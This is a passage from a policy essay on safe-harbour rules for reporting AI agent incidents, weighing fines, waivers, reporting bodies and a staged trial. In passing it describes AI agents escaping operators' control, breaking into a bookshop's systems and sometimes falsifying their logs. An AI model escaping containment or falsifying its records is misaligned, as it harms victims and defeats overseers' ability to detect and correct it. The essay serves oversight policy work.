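The three-day limit forces the developer to decide before it knows whether the shop could trace the break-in. Preserving the logs also makes it harder for the developer to hide what happened. In return, the developer gets the waiver and is free to let the engineer explain the mistake in writing, which many of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed discouraged.

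Protected documents would be hard to separate from unprotected ones. Engineers usually write one analysis to both fix the fault and report it. Under Moran's bill, that analysis might lose protection because they didn't write it solely for the report. Lawyers could respond by keeping two sets of documents or claiming that everything was written for the report.

### Why the penalty for silence should stay

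Suppose disclosing the bookshop incident costs the developer $100,000, made up of the $40,000 in compensation and $60,000 in legal fees and bad publicity. It would pay the same amount if someone exposed the incident later. The fine for the break-in is $1m, and the extra fine for hiding it is either nothing or $2m, the most that Moran's bill would allow for one day of a violation. By the earlier formula, reporting becomes cheaper than silence once the chance of exposure passes these levels:

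| | No extra fine for silence | $2m extra fine for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine even after a prompt report | 100% | 35% |
| Fine waived after a prompt report | 9% | 3% |

The waiver and the penalty each help, but they work best together. The waiver spares a company that comes forward from paying the $1m, and the penalty discourages companies from hiding an incident in the hope that nobody finds out.

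The combination also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for failures. At a 10% chance of exposure, a developer that never looks expects to lose $110,000. If it looks, finds the break-in and hides it, it expects to lose $310,000. If it looks and reports, it loses $100,000 with the waiver and $1.1m without it. With the waiver, looking and reporting costs $10,000 less than not looking, before counting the cost of monitoring. Below about a 9% chance of exposure, it no longer costs less, so the law would also need to set minimum standards for monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026) similarly argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if the law requires companies to report the results of risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for the assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them.

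Reporting is cheaper with these figures because the incident was minor. If lawsuits and bad publicity raised the cost of disclosure to $3m, the same waiver and penalty would make reporting cheaper than silence only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. A safe harbour of this kind would probably lead companies to report many small failures but few disasters.

### Carelessness and evidence for victims

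A developer that expects no fine may spend less on containing its agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. The conditional waiver meets part of this objection, because the developer still compensates the bookshop and loses the waiver if it ignored warnings. A regulator could also reduce the fine instead of waiving it, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

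Excluding repeat offenders, as the ASRS waiver does, is harder. OpenAI's record of more than 80 losses of control suggests that a frontier developer would lose the waiver almost immediately and then have less reason to report. It would make more sense to exclude failures that recur because the company didn't make a promised repair. GovAI wants developers to make repair plans and someone to check that developers follow them, which would provide a record of whether promised repairs were made.

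Victims object that the best evidence of negligence may be in a report they can't use. Supporters of these protections usually reply that the facts remain available, and a duty to preserve logs might even leave the bookshop with better evidence than before. But logs may show only that the agent used an open connection, and they won't show that an engineer had warned a manager about it in conversation. The shop's lawyer could question both of them under oath, but that may cost too much to be worthwhile for a $40,000 claim.

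A fairer arrangement would give victims the facts in the report, including which systems the agent entered and what it changed, but protect the explanation of why the incident happened. US law treats medical records and hospitals' analyses of errors in a similar way. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from discovery. This is some evidence that protection matters, but the survey only measured what physicians said they would do, and most AI reports would come from companies rather than individuals.

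### Companies may not respond as pilots do

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. NASA was as independent a recipient for railways as for aviation, so a trusted recipient doesn't guarantee that companies will join. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

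Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, argued that lawmakers would find it politically hard to offer AI companies immunity after so many containment failures. Flores added that an AI oversight body, unlike air traffic controllers, could not see what is happening without a report. That is true of failures on a developer's own servers, but outsiders revealed the Hugging Face and wiki incidents before OpenAI did.

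These objections are stronger against voluntary schemes than against a compulsory scheme that protects companies that report. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. If every developer had to report the same kinds of failure, an individual report would attract less attention, and no company could gain an advantage by opting out. Protected channels for employees would also make it riskier for managers to stay silent.

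### Who should receive the reports

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA. In *Safe for Whom?*, he notes that the draft builds SAFE around its members and would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers such concerns by promising independent governance in which no single company or industry segment controls the findings. That may prevent one member from dominating, but the members could still share an interest in playing down a problem. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies whose failures SAFE would study.

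NIST would be more independent of the industry, and it doesn't regulate AI companies. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which would enforce Moran's bill and house the new regulator under the FRONTIER Act. If either bill became law, developers might trust NIST less, much as pilots distrusted a reporting programme run by their regulator, the FAA.

This is one reason to separate learning from enforcement. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need two systems, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They also point out that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own supervision look bad. In the bookshop case, the developer could send its full explanation to a learning body with no power to punish. The regulator would receive only a short notice of what happened and when. If it decided to investigate, it would use its own powers to obtain logs.

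Separating the two bodies has drawbacks. Both may ask the same engineers the same questions, and the regulator may miss a danger that the learning body already understands. The law would have to specify when information must be shared between them, for instance if an agent is still outside its operator's control or a victim doesn't know about the break-in. A company could plan around clear exceptions, but if officials could share whatever seemed relevant, the company's original fear would return.

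Another objection is that if only members or officials can read the reports, other developers may repeat the same mistake and the public may not know how often agents escape. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone can review. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it couldn't block publication on its own. NASA does something similar with CALLBACK. Moran's bill doesn't meet this standard because it would require the government to inform four congressional leaders and six committee chairs, but not to publish even a summary.

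Publishing lessons wouldn't always be enough. If the bookshop's customers had lost their credit card details, they would need to know which company was responsible and what it had taken. Confidentiality is easier to defend for a near miss, because nobody needs to protect themselves or claim compensation.

### How much companies should have to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the important ones. It also argues that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. It would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, however, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of an agent that tests a boundary and fails (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic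 Threat Intel Sharing*).

A reporting requirement wouldn't necessarily produce an overwhelming number of reports. If ten developers each reported 100 incidents and near misses a year, they would file 1,000 reports annually, about as many as ASRS receives from airline and air taxi pilots in a week. But requiring a report for every command that a safeguard blocked could produce millions. The rule needs to separate routine blocks from cases where an agent got past at least one safeguard or where only luck prevented harm.

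A very narrow definition can exclude incidents that officials need to know about. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In a study cited by Wei and Heim, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Officials may also need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, so Arnold and Llerena object to laws that require a report only after the company has established this. They would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller account once the company had contained the problem.

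The Frontier Model Forum also fears that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by making the duty depend on the incident itself. A developer that discovered an agent's escape would then have to report it whether or not it had told its competitors. Sharing would still leave a record of when the developer knew, so the developer might wait to talk to competitors until it had filed its report, though a short reporting deadline would limit that delay.

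### A test that could settle the dispute

A regulator could test whether a safe harbour works by introducing it in stages. Suppose 200 hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI agents had the same duties to report incidents and preserve logs, and used the same reporting form. The regulator would divide them at random into four groups of 50 and extend the safe harbour to one more group every six months. Until the last group joined, it could compare protected organisations with those still waiting, and new models and changes in press coverage would affect both. The safe harbour would cover only incidents that happened after a group joined, so nobody could gain by saving up old failures.

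The regulator could waive its own fines, but it would need a new law to keep reports out of private lawsuits. Phasing in the protection might make such a law easier to accept, since every organisation would eventually get the same protection.

The trial would also need a way to find failures that nobody reported. Auditors could search a random sample of agents' logs without knowing what the organisation had disclosed. Because agents sometimes falsify their logs, researchers could also set up decoy servers and record any agent that broke in. Automatic alerts would help show which failures staff had noticed. Suppose staff had noticed 100 of the failures that auditors found in each group. If they had reported 70 in the protected group and 50 in the other, leniency would appear to have raised the reporting rate by 20 percentage points.

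Two independent searches can also give an estimate of the total number of failures. If auditors find *A* failures, the organisation reports *B*, and *M* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

*N = A × B / M*

If auditors find 50 failures, companies report 60, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. This assumes that failures on one list are no more likely than other failures to be on the second. Obvious failures would probably appear on both, so the true total would tend to be higher than the estimate.

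Auditors would have to keep most of their findings from the regulator. Otherwise both groups in the trial would expect to get caught, and even unprotected organisations would report. But it would be wrong to hide a continuing danger or leave a victim uninformed, so auditors would have to disclose those cases, and the trial would reveal less about the most serious failures.

Besides the share of failures reported, researchers should record how long each report took, compare its explanation with the logs, and count failures per million agent runs. If protected organisations reported more without having more failures, that would be good evidence for leniency. If their failure rate rose, that would support the objection that protection encourages carelessness. If protected and unprotected organisations both began reporting far more than before, and at the same rate, the clearer rules and the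 audits would be a better explanation than the safe harbour.

Researchers would need about 90 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 50% to 70%, and more if many came from the same organisations. Finding enough failures may not be difficult, given OpenAI's 80 or more. But there are so few frontier developers that random assignment could easily put the most open companies in the same group. Giving each developer protection at a different date would still help. If reporting rose at each company when its protection began, but not at those still waiting, each new rise would make coincidence a less likely explanation.
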